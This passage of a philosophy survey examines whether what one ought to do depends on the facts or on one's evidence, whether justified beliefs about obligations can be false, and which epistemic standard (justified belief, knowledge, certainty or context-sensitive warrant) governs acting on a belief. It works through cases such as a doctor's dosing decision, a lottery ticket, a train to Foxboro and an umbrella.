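The second half of the argument goes from "may" to "ought", and Way and Whiting offer two ways to make that step. One is to consider what would follow if the argument stopped at "may". Suppose you justifiably believe that you ought to go and see a new film, but you don't know that the first episode of a good television series is on at the same time. Perhaps this makes your belief false, because you may do either. But if an unknown fact can do that, a slightly weightier one, such as the episode's showing only once, should be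 able to make it wrong to go. The first half of the argument rules this out, so Way and Whiting conclude that unknown facts can't make the belief false by making either option permissible.

The other argument returns to Jill's decision. Suppose she justifiably believes that she ought to give the tablet. A decision against giving it would be justified only if she could correctly reason to it from other justified attitudes, and she has none that would allow this. She also can't justifiably leave the matter undecided, because whatever supports her belief also defeats the case for making no decision. The only decision she can justify is to give the tablet, so she ought to decide to give it, and therefore ought to give it.

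The reasoning is hard to fault if "justified" means the same thing throughout, but an objectivist can deny that it does. The objectivist can say that Jill makes no error in her reasoning, and that her decision is as sensible as the belief behind it, but that whether she *may* give the tablet depends on what it will do. Way and Whiting call this the hybrid view, since it judges her beliefs by her evidence and her actions by the facts. They think many philosophers hold it, and they direct their second argument against it.

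### One standard for belief and action

Way and Whiting go through the best-known arguments about whether "ought" depends on the facts or on the agent's perspective, and find that each works equally well for belief and for action.

The arguments from three-option cases, advice and hindsight apply to belief as well as action. In three-option cases, the sensible doctor gives the safe drug, which is supposed to show that what you ought to do depends on your perspective. Similarly, if a fair coin has landed heads and you haven't seen it, the sensible thing is to suspend judgement, although "heads" is the true answer. Advice is supposed to show that what you ought to do depends on the facts, because advisers draw on what they know and the other person doesn't. An adviser who knows that Smith's fingerprints were on the gun can equally tell you that you ought to *believe* Smith is guilty. In hindsight,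 a doctor whose pill did harm might say "I shouldn't have given it", or just as well "I should never have believed it would work".

If the arguments always come in pairs, nothing supports the hybrid view. Either the facts determine both what Jill ought to do and what she ought to believe, or her perspective does. Either way, whatever justifies her in believing that she ought to give the tablet also makes it true that she ought to.

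The pairs don't match perfectly. McHugh and Way, in *Objectivism and Perspectivism about the Epistemic Ought*, examine the view that you may believe something if and only if it is true. Someone who holds this view can say that you may believe the coin landed heads, but that you may also suspend judgement. In the original drug case, however, objectivism implies that Jill may not choose the safe drug.

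McHugh and Way therefore need a different case. One doctor has irrefutable evidence that a certain drug is the cure and plainly ought to believe it. A second doctor is in the same situation but lacks access to some of the evidence. If access to evidence makes no difference to what people ought to believe, the second doctor also ought to believe that the drug is the cure and would be wrong to suspend judgement, which is hard to accept.

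McHugh and Way also argue that making permission to believe depend on truth alone leaves no role for evidence. You believe that the sun will rise tomorrow because it has risen before. Tomorrow's sunrise caused neither the earlier ones nor your belief. So if only tomorrow's sunrise could make the belief permissible, you would never believe it *because* it was permissible, however well you reasoned from the past. McHugh and Way take this as a reason to think that evidence determines what people ought to believe. Combined with Way and Whiting's claim that belief and action are alike in this respect, this suggests that evidence also determines what people ought to do.

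The reasons for believing that one ought to do something might differ from the reasons for doing it. For example, a colleague's word can be a reason to believe that a drug is the right one, but it doesn't make the drug right. Way and Whiting consider a reliable friend who tells you that you ought to go to the cinema. They reply that such testimony usually provides other reasons as well. If someone trustworthy tells you that you ought to eat cabbage, you can infer that cabbage is probably healthy, which is a reason to eat it. Where no such inference is possible, they doubt that the testimony justifies the belief at all. Their example, adapted from Philippa Foot, is a reliable source who tells you not to look at hedgehogs by moonlight when you have no idea why.

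Jill's position is more like the cabbage eater's, since she can infer that the tablet's benefits outweigh its risks. But unlike the cabbage eater, she has data showing that they don't. Way and Whiting's reply applies to her only if the inference from the report counts for more than figures whose significance she hasn't worked out.

### Can there be obligations that one may not believe in?

A related principle runs in the opposite direction, from what one ought to do to what one may believe. Kiesewetter (2016), in *You ought to f only if you may believe that you ought*, takes an example from John Broome. The fish on your plate contains salmonella, but you have no evidence of this. Broome thinks the salmonella could still make it the case that you ought not to eat the fish. Kiesewetter disagrees, because you lack sufficient reason to believe that you ought not to eat it. His argument goes as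 follows:

1. It must be possible in principle to respond correctly to everything one ought to do and believe. This means complying with each requirement while believing that one is under it.
2. Suppose you ought to leave the fish but lack sufficient reason to believe that you ought to.
3. People ought not to believe things without sufficient reason. So you ought not to believe that you ought to leave the fish.
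4. To respond correctly to the requirement to leave the fish, you would have to believe that you ought to leave it. To comply with the requirement in step 3, you would have to lack that belief.
5. Nobody can do both, so the supposition in step 2 is false.

One might object that some reasons disappear as soon as a person responds to them. In Mark Schroeder's example, Nate loves surprise parties and one is waiting for him at home. If he believes he ought to go to the surprise party, it will not be a surprise. Kiesewetter replies that Nate ought to go home, because a surprise is waiting there, and that he can believe he ought to go home without spoiling the surprise.

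In *Just Do It?*, Dutant and Littlejohn examine two principles. UP is the principle that if you ought to do something, you have justification to believe that you ought to. DOWN is Way and Whiting's thesis that if you justifiably judge that you ought to do something, you ought to do it. Dutant and Littlejohn think that Kiesewetter's argument for UP, if it works, also supports DOWN. The same reasoning applied to permissions would show that if you may do something, you have justification to believe that you may. Suppose you have justification to believe that you ought to give the tablet, but the belief is false. Then you may refrain, so you also have justification to believe that you may refrain. You would then have justification to believe something and to believe its negation, which they take to be impossible.

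Their main objection to UP comes from a case they call Diving. Agnes dives into the water. After one second you have no duty to jump in and look for her, but after 600 seconds you do. There must therefore be a first second at which you ought to jump. You couldn't tell that second from the one before, so you couldn't know that your duty had begun. Dutant and Littlejohn add that if you can tell that you aren't in a position to know something, you aren't justified in believing it. So for at least one second you have a duty that you aren't justified in believing you have.

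The case works only if there is an exact moment when the duty begins. Dutant and Littlejohn admit that it is controversial to think vague matters have such sharp boundaries, and someone who thinks the duty has none can ignore the case.

In Feed the Children, a case that doesn't rely on vagueness, Agnes faces a million hungry children and knows that she can feed all but one of them. She can't tell which child is the exception. When Alice steps forward with an empty bowl, Agnes can't know that she is able to feed her. If people ought to do only what they can, Agnes also can't know that she ought to feed Alice. Dutant and Littlejohn conclude that she isn't justified in believing that she ought to, for the same reason that people aren't justified in believing that a particular lottery ticket will lose. But if Alice is hungry and Agnes can in fact feed her, it seems obvious that she ought to,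 whereas UP implies that she has no such duty.

Defenders of UP could reply that a chance of 999,999 in a million is enough to justify the belief. They could also say that Agnes ought to *offer* Alice the food, which she knows she can do. Offering it is an excellent bet, and Agnes can be justified in believing this without believing that the offer will succeed. In Dutant and Littlejohn's second version of the case, Agnes can feed every child, but one of them is only slightly peckish, so feeding that child would be kind but not a duty. A perspectivist can say that Agnes ought to feed them all, since each child is almost certainly hungry. This answers the case, but it makes her duty depend on the probabilities instead of on which children are hungry.

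### Evidence that could not mislead

Dutant and Littlejohn's other objections affect DOWN more directly. In another version of Feed the Children, Agnes has strong evidence, for each of the million children, that she ought to feed that child. Then an excellent source tells her that there is exactly one child she ought not to feed. Agnes's earlier evidence could be the same whether or not the source is right.

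But suppose strong evidence is enough to justify a belief. Then before the source spoke, Agnes justifiably believed of each child that she ought to feed it. By DOWN, all million beliefs were true, so the source can't have been right. Dutant and Littlejohn call this *the problem of infallible evidence*. Strong evidence about almost anything can mislead, and it would be strange if evidence about duties never could.

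Adding UP makes the problem worse. If Agnes ought to feed each child, she ought to feed all of them, and by UP she has justification to believe that she ought to. Yet small doubts about each child should add up. If each of the million beliefs were 99.9999% likely to be true and the chances of error were independent, the probability that all were true would be only about 37%. Dutant and Littlejohn call the disappearance of these doubts *the problem of evaporating uncertainty*.

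The same thing happens with beliefs about beliefs. If people always have justification to believe that what they may do or believe is permissible, then anyone justified in believing that it is raining also has justification to believe that this belief is justified, and so on without end. But a person can have good evidence for something without having good evidence that their evidence is good.

Mistakes about ability cause a further problem for DOWN. Two people with the same evidence might both conclude that they ought to go to the cinema, though one of them is locked in without knowing it. If people ought to do only what they can, the locked-in person's conclusion is false, so by DOWN it is not justified. If justification depends on evidence alone, the other person's conclusion isn't justified either, even though that person can go. Since almost any action could fail in some unexpected way,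 hardly anyone would ever be justified in believing that they ought to do anything, even wiggle a finger.

Way and Whiting have two answers to this last problem. They suggest that perspectivists should treat an unknown inability like any other unknown fact, as making no difference to what people ought to do. Failing that, they would restrict the thesis to actions the agent can perform. Kiesewetter is sympathetic to such a restriction. The restriction saves the thesis from the case of the locked door, but does not explain why evidence about an action's risks and benefits could never mislead.

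Perspectivists explain this by saying that what Agnes ought to do depends on her evidence, so strong evidence that she ought to feed a child helps to create the duty rather than pointing to a separate fact about her duty that she might get wrong. Dutant and Littlejohn think this gets things backwards, particularly for evidence about values. Suppose someone acquires strong but misleading evidence that it is permissible to steal kidneys from the rich and give them to the poor. It would be absurd to say that the evidence made the thefts permissible. Some perspectivists can avoid saying this because they hold that duties depend on the agent's evidence about ordinary facts but on the *true* moral principles. They then have to deny that the thief's belief is justified, however good the evidence for it looks.

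### What is left of the principle

Dutant and Littlejohn discuss a weaker principle that avoids the problem about ability: if someone justifiably believes that they ought to do something, they *may* do it. The first half of Way and Whiting's argument went no further than this. The principle also follows from a rule against doing something while believing that one ought not to do it. Suppose Jill ought to give the injection, but may believe that she ought not to. Then she may give it while believing that she ought not to, which the rule forbids. So if she ought to give the injection, she may not believe that she ought not to. By the same reasoning, if she may believe that she ought to give the tablet, giving it can't be wrong.

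On the weaker principle, a justified belief about what one ought to do can be false, but only because doing something else is also permissible. It implies that Jill can't be justified in believing that she ought to give the tablet if giving it is wrong. Its defenders must therefore still explain why evidence can't mislead her in that way. Dutant and Littlejohn ask why a trusted guru's word should justify a belief except when the guru recommends something wrong.

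The same question arises for a judgement that an option is merely a *good* bet, which supports "I may take this" rather than "I ought to take this". Dutant and Littlejohn consider the corresponding principle that an action is right if someone justifiably judges that it would be right. This principle also avoids the problem about ability, but evidence that an action is permissible seems as fallible as evidence that it is required.

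Littlejohn, in *Objectivism and Subjectivism in Epistemology*, gives the simplest explanation, that no justified belief is false. He begins with duties that don't depend on what anyone knows, such as the duty not to punish the innocent. If a judge could justifiably believe that she ought to sentence an innocent person, either the duty would lapse or a justified belief would lead her to do wrong. Littlejohn rejects both options and concludes that her belief is not justified. He sees nothing special about beliefs about duties, so he holds that any belief must be true to be justified, and eventually argues that only knowledge is justified.

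On this account, the weaker principle and DOWN are both true but of little use to someone making a decision. Jill would be justified in trusting her colleague only on the days when the sum was right, and she could not tell which days those were.

### Evidence that misleads about itself

The debate so far has mostly assumed that people can tell what their evidence supports, but Jill hasn't done so, and perhaps can't. Philosophers call evidence about what one's evidence supports, such as the colleague's report, *higher-order evidence*. A judgement that an option is a good bet is about evidence, so misleading higher-order evidence is especially likely to make it false.

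A person's evidence can make a claim likely while also making it likely that the claim is *not* likely on that evidence. Lasonen-Aarnio shows in *Enkrasia or evidentialism?* that this creates a paradox. If people should believe what their evidence supports, this person should believe the claim and also believe that it is irrational to believe it. Many philosophers regard this combination, called *epistemic akrasia*, as a standard example of irrationality.

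Changing the theory of justification does not remove the problem. Suppose the rule is that you may believe something only if it is sufficiently likely on your evidence and there is at most a 50% chance that it is not sufficiently likely. A belief might meet both conditions, with that chance at only 30%. But your evidence about the 30% figure might also be misleading, and make it 95% likely that the figure is above 50%. The rule would then allow you to hold the belief and also to believe that the rule forbids it. Lasonen-Aarnio argues that almost any theory that permits some false beliefs will permit false beliefs about what it permits.

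Her solution is to give up the rule against akrasia. The akratic believer may have exactly the beliefs that the evidence supports. But such people have bad dispositions, because they tend to ignore reasons that are both conclusive and conspicuous. This distinction between beliefs and dispositions fits a doctor who ignores a reliable colleague's calculation and relies on the data without doing the calculation. The data support the treatment this time, but a doctor with that habit will usually do worse than one who listens to reliable colleagues.

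David Christensen reaches a similar conclusion by considering disagreement. According to conciliationism, people should become less confident in an opinion when equally competent people reject it. But competent philosophers reject conciliationism, so its supporters should become less confident in it too. They may then believe as it recommends while thinking it irrational to do so. Christensen's *Epistemic Akrasia* (2022) argues that some akratic beliefs are rational and that akrasia itself is not what is wrong with the typical ones. One defense of such beliefs is that the akratic person can expect them to be more accurate than the rational alternatives. His *Thoroughly Modest Believing* (2026) examines this defense. According to the abstract of a talk on the paper at UMass, he concludes that akrasia can be rational, but that the appeal to accuracy does not work in general and isn't needed.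 *The Rationality of Epistemic Akrasia* (Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio 2021) also defends akratic belief.

Others resist this view. Titelbaum argues that a mistake about what rationality requires is always a failure of rationality, so misleading evidence can never make it rational. *Epistemic Akrasia and Treacherous Propositions* argues that the connection between justification and truth makes akratic belief wrong on purely epistemic grounds, not just because it leads to odd actions and assertions.

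If akratic belief can be rational, Way and Whiting's argument is less secure. They rely on a link between judging that one ought to act and deciding to act, while these papers are mostly about belief. One could accept the link for action and reject the corresponding one for belief, but someone who argues that the same standard applies to both needs a good reason to treat them differently.

### What Jill ought to do

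The case that the report changes what Jill ought to do is strongest if she has no other evidence. Suppose that when her colleague makes a mistake, a tablet that seemed to be worth 9 is really worth 0. If this happens in one report out of a hundred, giving the tablet is worth 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 0 = 8.91 on average, compared with 6 for the injection. Ignoring the report would be better only if the colleague were wrong more than a third of the time. Kiesewetter's principle supports the same conclusion. If the report leaves Jill without sufficient reason to believe that she ought to give the injection, it isn't true that she ought to give it.

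But the calculation leaves out the file. Anyone who took in both the report and the data and reasoned perfectly would put the risk at 20% and the tablet's value at 0. If what Jill ought to do depends on what her evidence supports, whether or not she has worked it out, she ought to give the injection. This is the straightforward verdict on the evidence-based views of Zimmerman and Mason. But Jill believes, apparently with good reason, that she ought to do something else. Defenders of these views have to say either that her belief isn't justified or that she can be justified in believing she ought to give the wrong treatment.

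The remaining verdict is that Jill does wrong but has an excuse. Littlejohn supports this kind of verdict by pointing to what people owe afterwards. If you punish someone who turns out to be innocent, you have to make amends in a way that bystanders don't, however good your evidence was. Jill might owe something to a patient who had a severe reaction. But she might owe the same if the risk really had been 2% and the patient had been unlucky, and few people would say she acted wrongly in that case. A duty to make amends is therefore poor evidence that she lacked justification. Calling her merely excused also makes it sound as if she made the mistake, when her colleague did.

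Much depends on whether Jill could have found her colleague's arithmetic mistake. If she has no time to do the sum, or couldn't do it reliably, the figures in the file are no use to her. It is then most plausible that she ought to give the tablet, and is justified in doing so, even though the arithmetic is wrong. If the sum would take her a minute and nothing else is urgent, a 20% risk of severe harm is a good reason to do it, and giving the tablet without checking is unreasonable even though it was reasonable to trust her colleague. Kiesewetter holds that what people ought to do depends on the evidence they would have if they looked for it as they should. On that view, Jill ought to give the injection in this second case.

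## How strong the grounds must be before one acts on a belief

Jill relied on her colleague's word that the tablet was the better bet. Most decisions also rest on plainer premises, such as "the bank will be open tomorrow" or "the patient will survive". People can rarely prove such premises before they have to act, so they need a standard for how well supported a belief must be. Many philosophers think justified belief is too weak a standard.

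### The knowledge norm

In *Knowledge and Action*, Hawthorne and Stanley argue that people should treat a proposition as a reason for acting only if they know it. This *knowledge norm of action* requires more than a justified belief, because a justified belief can be false, or true only by luck.

Much of the evidence comes from how people criticize each other. Suppose Hannah and Sarah are looking for a restaurant, and Hannah follows a hunch down the wrong street instead of asking for directions. Sarah can complain that Hannah shouldn't have gone that way, since she didn't know the restaurant was there. People can also be criticized when they turn out to be right. A doctor who uses a needle without knowing that it is safe seems negligent even if it is safe.

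Hawthorne and Stanley also defend a two-way version of the norm. Because much of what people know has no bearing on what they are deciding, this version covers only *p-dependent* choices, those in which one would prefer a different option if p were true than if p were false. For such choices, it is appropriate to treat p as a reason for acting if and only if one knows that p. "Appropriate" means permitted, so the norm does not require people to take account of everything they know.

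Their best-known example is a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a first prize of $5,000. Someone offers you a cent for your ticket, and you reason as follows:

1. My ticket will lose.
2. So if I keep it, I will get nothing.
3. If I sell it, I will get a cent.
4. So I ought to sell it.

This is absurd. Ignoring any smaller prizes, the ticket is worth 0.0001 × $5,000, or 50 cents. The mistake must be in the first step, even though it is 99.99% likely to be true. Hawthorne and Stanley think the most natural explanation is that you don't *know* the ticket will lose. If you had watched the draw and knew it had lost, the same reasoning would be fine.

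Expected utility can also explain why you shouldn't sell. A cent is a fair price only if the chance of losing is at least 99.9998%. Hawthorne and Stanley agree that the chance would have to be extremely close to 1, and add that the only readily available way to get that close is to know the result. So the case shows that selling is a mistake, but not that acting on an unknown premise is a mistake in itself.

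### A right act and an unfit premise

A better test is a case in which the act is right. Hawthorne and Stanley describe an operation that is worth performing despite a significant risk of killing the patient. The surgeon operates, but on the grounds that the patient will not die.

Suppose the risk of death is 10%, a successful operation is worth 50, death is worth −100 and not operating is worth 0. The operation then has an expected value of 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × (−100) = 35, so the surgeon is right to operate. But if success were worth only 5, the expected value would be 4.5 − 10 = −5.5. A surgeon who took the patient's survival for granted would still see a gain of 5 and operate. They would also see no reason to warn the patient or prepare for an emergency.

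An act can therefore be right even when the premise behind it is unfit to act on, and the patient's survival would not make the premise any fitter. A better premise for the surgeon is that the operation is a good bet, meaning that it is likely enough to succeed to be worth the risk. The surgeon can know this without knowing whether the patient will live, and Hawthorne and Stanley accept known probabilities as reasons for acting.

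But under the knowledge norm, the surgeon must *know*, not just justifiably believe, that the operation is a good bet. Jill may have been justified in believing that the tablet was the better bet, but her belief was false, so she didn't know it.

### Gerken's sliding standard

Mikkel Gerken thinks that people may act on a belief only if they have enough warrant for it, and that how much is enough depends on the context in which they are deliberating (Gerken and Petersen, *Epistemic norms of assertion and action*). This kind of warrant does not guarantee that the belief is true. According to Vollet (2018) in *The Warrant Account and the Prominence of ‘Know’*, the amount required depends on what is at stake, how urgent the decision is, what other evidence and options are available, and the person's social role.

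Sometimes very little is enough. In one of Gerken's cases, someone believes that a game has started, but only because of a vague memory of what a tipsy stranger said in a bar the night before. That is far short of knowledge, but it seems a good enough reason to turn on the television. (A defender of the knowledge norm can reply that the viewer should act on the premise that the game *may* have started, which the viewer does know.)

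Sometimes even knowing something doesn't seem to be enough to justify acting on it. Jessica Brown describes a surgeon who examines a patient in the morning and decides to remove the diseased left kidney. That afternoon, with the patient already under anesthetic, the surgeon stops to read the records. A student asks whether she already knows which kidney it is. A nurse answers that of course she does, but she shouldn't operate without checking because a mistake would be terrible.

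Gerken's norm also explains why Jill should check her colleague's sum if she has time, even though the colleague's word might give her enough warrant to choose between two mild creams.

Gerken's critics ask what makes a given amount of warrant enough to act on. Beddor argues in *Certainty in Action* that the stakes alone can't determine this. Imagine a survey in which you pick a true statement from each of 100 pairs to win a keychain. One pair consists of "Boethius wrote *The Consolations of Philosophy*" and "Either 1 = 1 or Boethius wrote *The Consolations of Philosophy*". Hardly anything is at stake and you know that both are true, but you should still pick the second because it can't be false.

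Beddor objects to the proposal that you have enough warrant to act on a belief when having more would not change what you should do. Suppose a bet pays Mindy $1,000,000 if it snows tomorrow and costs her a cent if it doesn't, and the chance of snow is 1%. Mindy should take the bet, just as she should if she were certain of snow, but she shouldn't take it on the grounds that it will snow.

The snow case isn't much of a threat to Gerken, who can say that Mindy has no warrant for believing that it will snow. The survey poses a greater challenge, because it suggests that the warrant you need depends on whether a safer option is available with no added downside. That fits Gerken's list of relevant factors, but the list doesn't include a way to weigh them.

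### Justified or merely excused

Gerken's main argument against the knowledge norm is that people can reasonably act on well-supported beliefs that turn out to be false. Littlejohn, reviewing *Knowledge in an Uncertain World*, a 2009 book by Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, discusses such a case. Coop orders two gin and tonics, but one glass contains petrol instead of gin. He hands it to Audrey, who drinks it and becomes violently ill. Coop has every reason to think the glass contains gin. If he is entitled to act on that belief, people don't need knowledge to act.

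Some true beliefs raise the same problem. In an example from *Epistemic Normativity and the Justification-Excuse Distinction*, Ed reads the time from a normally reliable clock that stopped exactly 24 hours earlier. He is right that it is 8 a.m., but only by luck, so he doesn't know it. If he leaves for work because of what the clock shows, he hardly seems to have done anything wrong.

Hawthorne and Stanley reply that people like Coop violate the norm but have an excuse. Someone with every reason to think they know something can be excused for asserting it, even if it is false, and Hawthorne and Stanley think the same is true of acting on it. But they don't think a justified belief is always an excuse. A woman whose husband, Mordechai, has been missing in a war for five years reasonably concludes that he is dead, and remarries. When he returns from captivity, they say, he can fairly complain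 that she shouldn't have remarried without knowing he was dead. This seems harsh on her, but if his complaint is fair, Gerken can explain why by saying that remarrying calls for exceptionally strong evidence.

Gerken calls the excuse reply ad hoc. The reply needs an account of when people are excused. On one influential account, which Keith DeRose proposed for assertion, people are excused only if they reasonably believe they are complying with the norm. Nobody would criticize a small child for reaching for a realistic fake apple. But a child too young to think "I know there is an apple there" can't reasonably believe she is complying with a knowledge norm, so DeRose's account gives her no excuse, and the only reason left for saying she has one is to save the norm.

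One could weaken the account so that the child needs only good *grounds* for thinking that she knows, whether or not she can have that thought. Gerken objects that this has too little to do with the child. People usually excuse others for doing something creditable in unfortunate circumstances, and the child gets no credit for grounds she can't appreciate.

Timothy Williamson's account of excuses avoids this problem. On his view, people have an excuse for breaking a norm if they did what someone disposed to follow it would have done. Someone who normally acts only on knowledge would also reach for a convincing fake apple, so the child has an excuse regardless of her ability to think about herself.

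Critics still feel that someone who did everything right from their own point of view deserves more than an excuse. Fantl and McGrath say of Coop, "He is providing a justification, not an excuse." Littlejohn disagrees, arguing that people excuse wrongful acts by showing that the person acted reasonably. *Epistemic Normativity and the Justification-Excuse Distinction* suggests that having such an excuse is a positive achievement, since it involves exercising real cognitive abilities.

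If so, the two sides largely agree. Both can say that Coop used his judgement well and isn't to blame, and neither would have advised him to do anything else at the time. They disagree about whether he still acted on something he shouldn't have. That question matters more to someone judging his decision afterwards than it did to Coop when he picked up the glass.

### Why people say "know"

Anyone who denies that knowledge is the standard for acting on a belief has to explain why "you didn't know that" is such a natural criticism. Gerken argues in *The Roles of Knowledge Ascriptions in Epistemic Assessment* that a warrant account may explain this better than the knowledge norm does. Gerken claims that in normal situations, the amount of warrant that knowledge requires is frequently necessary for acting on a belief and very frequently sufficient. Asking whether someone knows is therefore a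 convenient approximation, since it is easier than working out how much warrant the situation calls for and usually gives the right answer.

Vollet thinks it would be a miracle if the warrant needed for action matched the warrant needed for knowledge so often. On Gerken's view, the first varies with the stakes, the urgency and much else, while the second is fixed. Very common choices, such as turning on the television, also seem to require much less than knowledge.

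Vollet argues that Gerken's claim wouldn't be enough even if it were true. Suppose that out of ten situations, knowledge-level warrant is necessary in seven and sufficient in nine. It may be both, and so exactly what the situation requires, in only six. In the other four, the right amount of warrant could be much higher or much lower. Gerken can set some of these aside as abnormal, as he does with Brown's surgeon. But if every situation that calls for much more or less than knowledge counts as abnormal, his claim is trivially true.

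These are good objections to Gerken's account of how people talk, but they don't show that knowledge is the standard for action. People also criticize each other for acting without being certain. Beddor cites Brown's example of a parent who scolds a teenager for leaving a party after midnight without knowing "for sure" that there would be a bus. If ordinary criticism reveals the standard, this example supports one stricter than knowledge.

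### How high stakes could destroy knowledge

Fantl and McGrath (2002), in *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification*, start from the idea that if you know something, acting on it shouldn't be a problem. In their 2009 book, they hold that anything you know is warranted enough to justify you in acting on it, whatever the action. They extend this to a justified belief that falls short of knowledge only because it is false, or true by luck, so they don't accept that people may act only on what they know.

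Their principle has a surprising consequence, which they illustrate with two cases. In the first, you are at Back Bay Station in Boston, about to take a train to Providence for a relaxing vacation. You ask a man beside you whether the train makes all the little stops, such as Foxboro. You would mildly prefer an express, but it hardly matters. He says it does, and that he was told so when he bought his ticket. Intuitively, you now know that the train stops in Foxboro.

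In the second case, your career depends on getting to Foxboro as soon as possible. You have a ticket for a train that leaves in two hours and will get you there just in time. You overhear the same sort of conversation about a train that leaves in 15 minutes. It would be foolish to rely on the man's answer without checking, since he or the ticket seller may have misunderstood the question.

Fantl and McGrath admit that intuitions about these cases are not decisive. They rely on a more general argument, which applies to the second case like this:

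1. Suppose you know that the train stops in Foxboro.
2. You know that if it stops there, the best thing you can do is board without checking.
3. So you know that boarding without checking is the best thing you can do.
4. So it is rational to board without checking.

Since it is not rational to do that, you don't know that the train stops in Foxboro. You have the same evidence as in the first case, where you do know it, so the difference must be in what you stand to lose. Philosophers call this view *pragmatic encroachment*. *Knowledge Norms*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that it follows from such principles because they imply that if it isn't proper to act on something, you don't know it.

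Expected utility can be used to explain when you should check, without reference to knowledge. Suppose the man is 95% likely to be right, checking loses you 1 unit of utility, and being wrong loses you 5 units in the first case and 1,000 in the second. Relying on his word then has an expected loss of 0.25 units in the first case and 50 in the second, so you should check only in the second. The controversial claim is that the larger possible loss also takes away your knowledge that he is right.

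Littlejohn finds this hard to believe. Suppose you ask whether Ben knows where Audrey is. It would be bizarre to answer that he probably does if you want to have coffee with her, but that he is less likely to know if you need to save her from ninjas. In Brown's case too, the nurse says that the surgeon knows which kidney to remove but should check anyway. Defenders of the principle can say that the surgeon doesn't know, or that she has to check because of her professional duties. Gerken's similar case, set in a minefield, involves no such duties.

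On Fantl and McGrath's test, you know something only if assuming it to be true would not change which options you should prefer. Hawthorne and Stanley are open to the idea that stakes affect knowledge, but they think Fantl and McGrath have the explanation backwards. According to Hawthorne and Stanley, it is irrational to board without checking *because* you don't know where the train stops. They also object that the test makes it hard to extend knowledge by deduction.

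Hawthorne and Stanley's example involves two laws, each of which would fine you £10 for choosing option A over option B. Each law is 90% likely to be in force, and there is an 80% chance that both are. Suppose A is worth £19 more than B before any fines. The expected fines are £18, so A is better. If you assume the first law is in force, the expected fines rise to about £18.89, so A is still better, and the same is true if you instead assume the second is. But if you assume both are in force, the fines are £20 and B is better. You could therefore pass the test for knowing that each law is in force, but not for knowing that both are.

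To avoid this result, Hawthorne and Stanley assign a probability of 1 to everything a person knows. But then, if you know that the bank is open, you should bet on it at any odds, however high the stakes. They reply that knowledge disappears when the stakes rise, but admit that this doesn't help with small bets at terrible odds, such as risking three dollars to win a tiny fraction of a penny. They also reply that someone who accepts such a bet may be choosing correctly but showing a dangerous disposition, since they would also accept when they only seemed to know. Fantl and McGrath likewise say that the offer of a bet can remove your knowledge. Littlejohn thinks this will satisfy only people who already accept their view.

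The dispute makes little difference to what someone on the platform should do. They should check where the train stops, whether the stakes mean that they no longer know or that knowing isn't enough to act on.

### Certainty

Beddor concludes from cases like the survey that the standard is higher than knowledge. In another case, which he takes from Baron Reed, Hugo gets a jellybean for each correct answer about Roman history and a painful shock for each wrong one. Hugo knows that Caesar was born in 100 BC, but not with absolute certainty, so he should keep quiet. On Beddor's view, people may rely on a proposition if and only if it is *epistemically certain* for them, which means their epistemic position permits them to have no doubt about it.

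One objection is that almost nothing is certain. Beddor replies that the standard for "certain", like the standard for "flat", depends on context. A pavement can count as flat in ordinary conversation even though a desk is flatter, and "the store is open" can count as certain when you set out to go shopping. Once you wonder whether the store closed early, that claim may no longer count as certain. You can then rely on the premise that the store is very likely open. That may still be enough to justify driving there, or it may be better to phone first.

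A worry about this view is that people might become entitled to rely on more of their beliefs just by thinking of fewer ways to be wrong. Beddor can partly answer this worry because he also allows the stakes to raise the standard. On his view, Hawthorne and Stanley's surgeon still has to reason from the patient's chance of survival, because she can't be certain that the patient will survive.

### Whether the standard is epistemic at all

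Simion (2018), in *No Epistemic Norm for Action*, thinks it is a mistake to call these proposals epistemic norms just because they concern how much support a belief needs. If your sister gets carsick at 50 km/h, you should drive more slowly, but that is a moral rule about speed, not a traffic rule. Similarly, a rule about how much warrant you need before acting can be moral or prudential. Most actions, such as buying chocolate, don't aim at knowledge or any other epistemic good, so Simion sees no reason for an epistemic norm to govern them. Assertion is different because it passes on knowledge. Practical reasoning may have an epistemic norm too, since one of its aims is to find out what one ought to do.

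Fassio, in *Is there an epistemic norm of practical reasoning?*, doubts that practical reasoning has an epistemic norm at all. On his view, a premise is appropriate if it really is a reason for or against the action, whatever the person knows about it. Checking one's evidence helps one comply with this norm, much as glancing at the speedometer helps a driver keep to the speed limit.

Simion's argument makes it less surprising that the required level of support rises with the stakes. A theory of knowledge has to explain why the harm a mistake would do is relevant, but moral and prudential rules are already about such harm. If Brown's surgeon removed a kidney without checking the records, the most natural complaint would be that she had been careless with her patient's life.

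## Acting on a probability instead of a predicted result

A surgeon can know that an operation is a good bet without knowing that the patient will live. Jill's position is more extreme. She knows that drug A is the best bet for John's skin complaint, and she also knows that it isn't the best drug. If she is justified in prescribing it, her justification can't come from a prediction that it will turn out best. This suggests the following argument:

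1. A person can justifiably believe that an option is the best bet while justifiably denying that it is objectively best.
2. Someone in this position is justified in taking the option because they believe it is the best bet.
3. They don't believe that the option is objectively best, so no such belief justifies them.
4. So a justified belief that an option is the best bet is a ground for action in its own right, separate from any belief about which option is objectively best.

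The first premise is hard to deny. Even if only beliefs that amount to knowledge are justified, as Littlejohn holds, Jill meets the condition, because she knows both things.

Someone might object to the third premise on the grounds that Jill has another belief about what is best, namely that she *ought* to prescribe A. But she believes this because she judges A to be the best bet, so the belief is a step from that judgement to her decision.

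Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Objectivists can accept it if "justified" means only that Jill acts reasonably. Other critics say that Jill is justified because she *knows* that A is the best bet, and that a justified belief would not be enough. Others say that her credences and values justify her choice, and that a belief about the bet adds nothing. Jill has the justified belief, the knowledge and the right credences, so we need cases where someone has only some of these to find out which of them matters.

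### The umbrella

Stephen Schiffer gives a case in which someone seems to act well without knowledge. A person who is 40% confident that it will rain takes an umbrella on a walk. They don't know or even believe that it will rain, but taking the umbrella is clearly sensible.

Suppose the walker's options have these values:

| Plan | If it rains (40%) | If it stays dry (60%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
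| Walk with an umbrella | −2 | 5 | 2.2 |
| Walk without one | −8 | 6 | 0.4 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these values, the umbrella example is another three-option case. Staying at home is best if it rains, and walking without the umbrella is best if it stays dry. Taking the umbrella is the best bet, even though the walker knows it won't turn out to be the best option.

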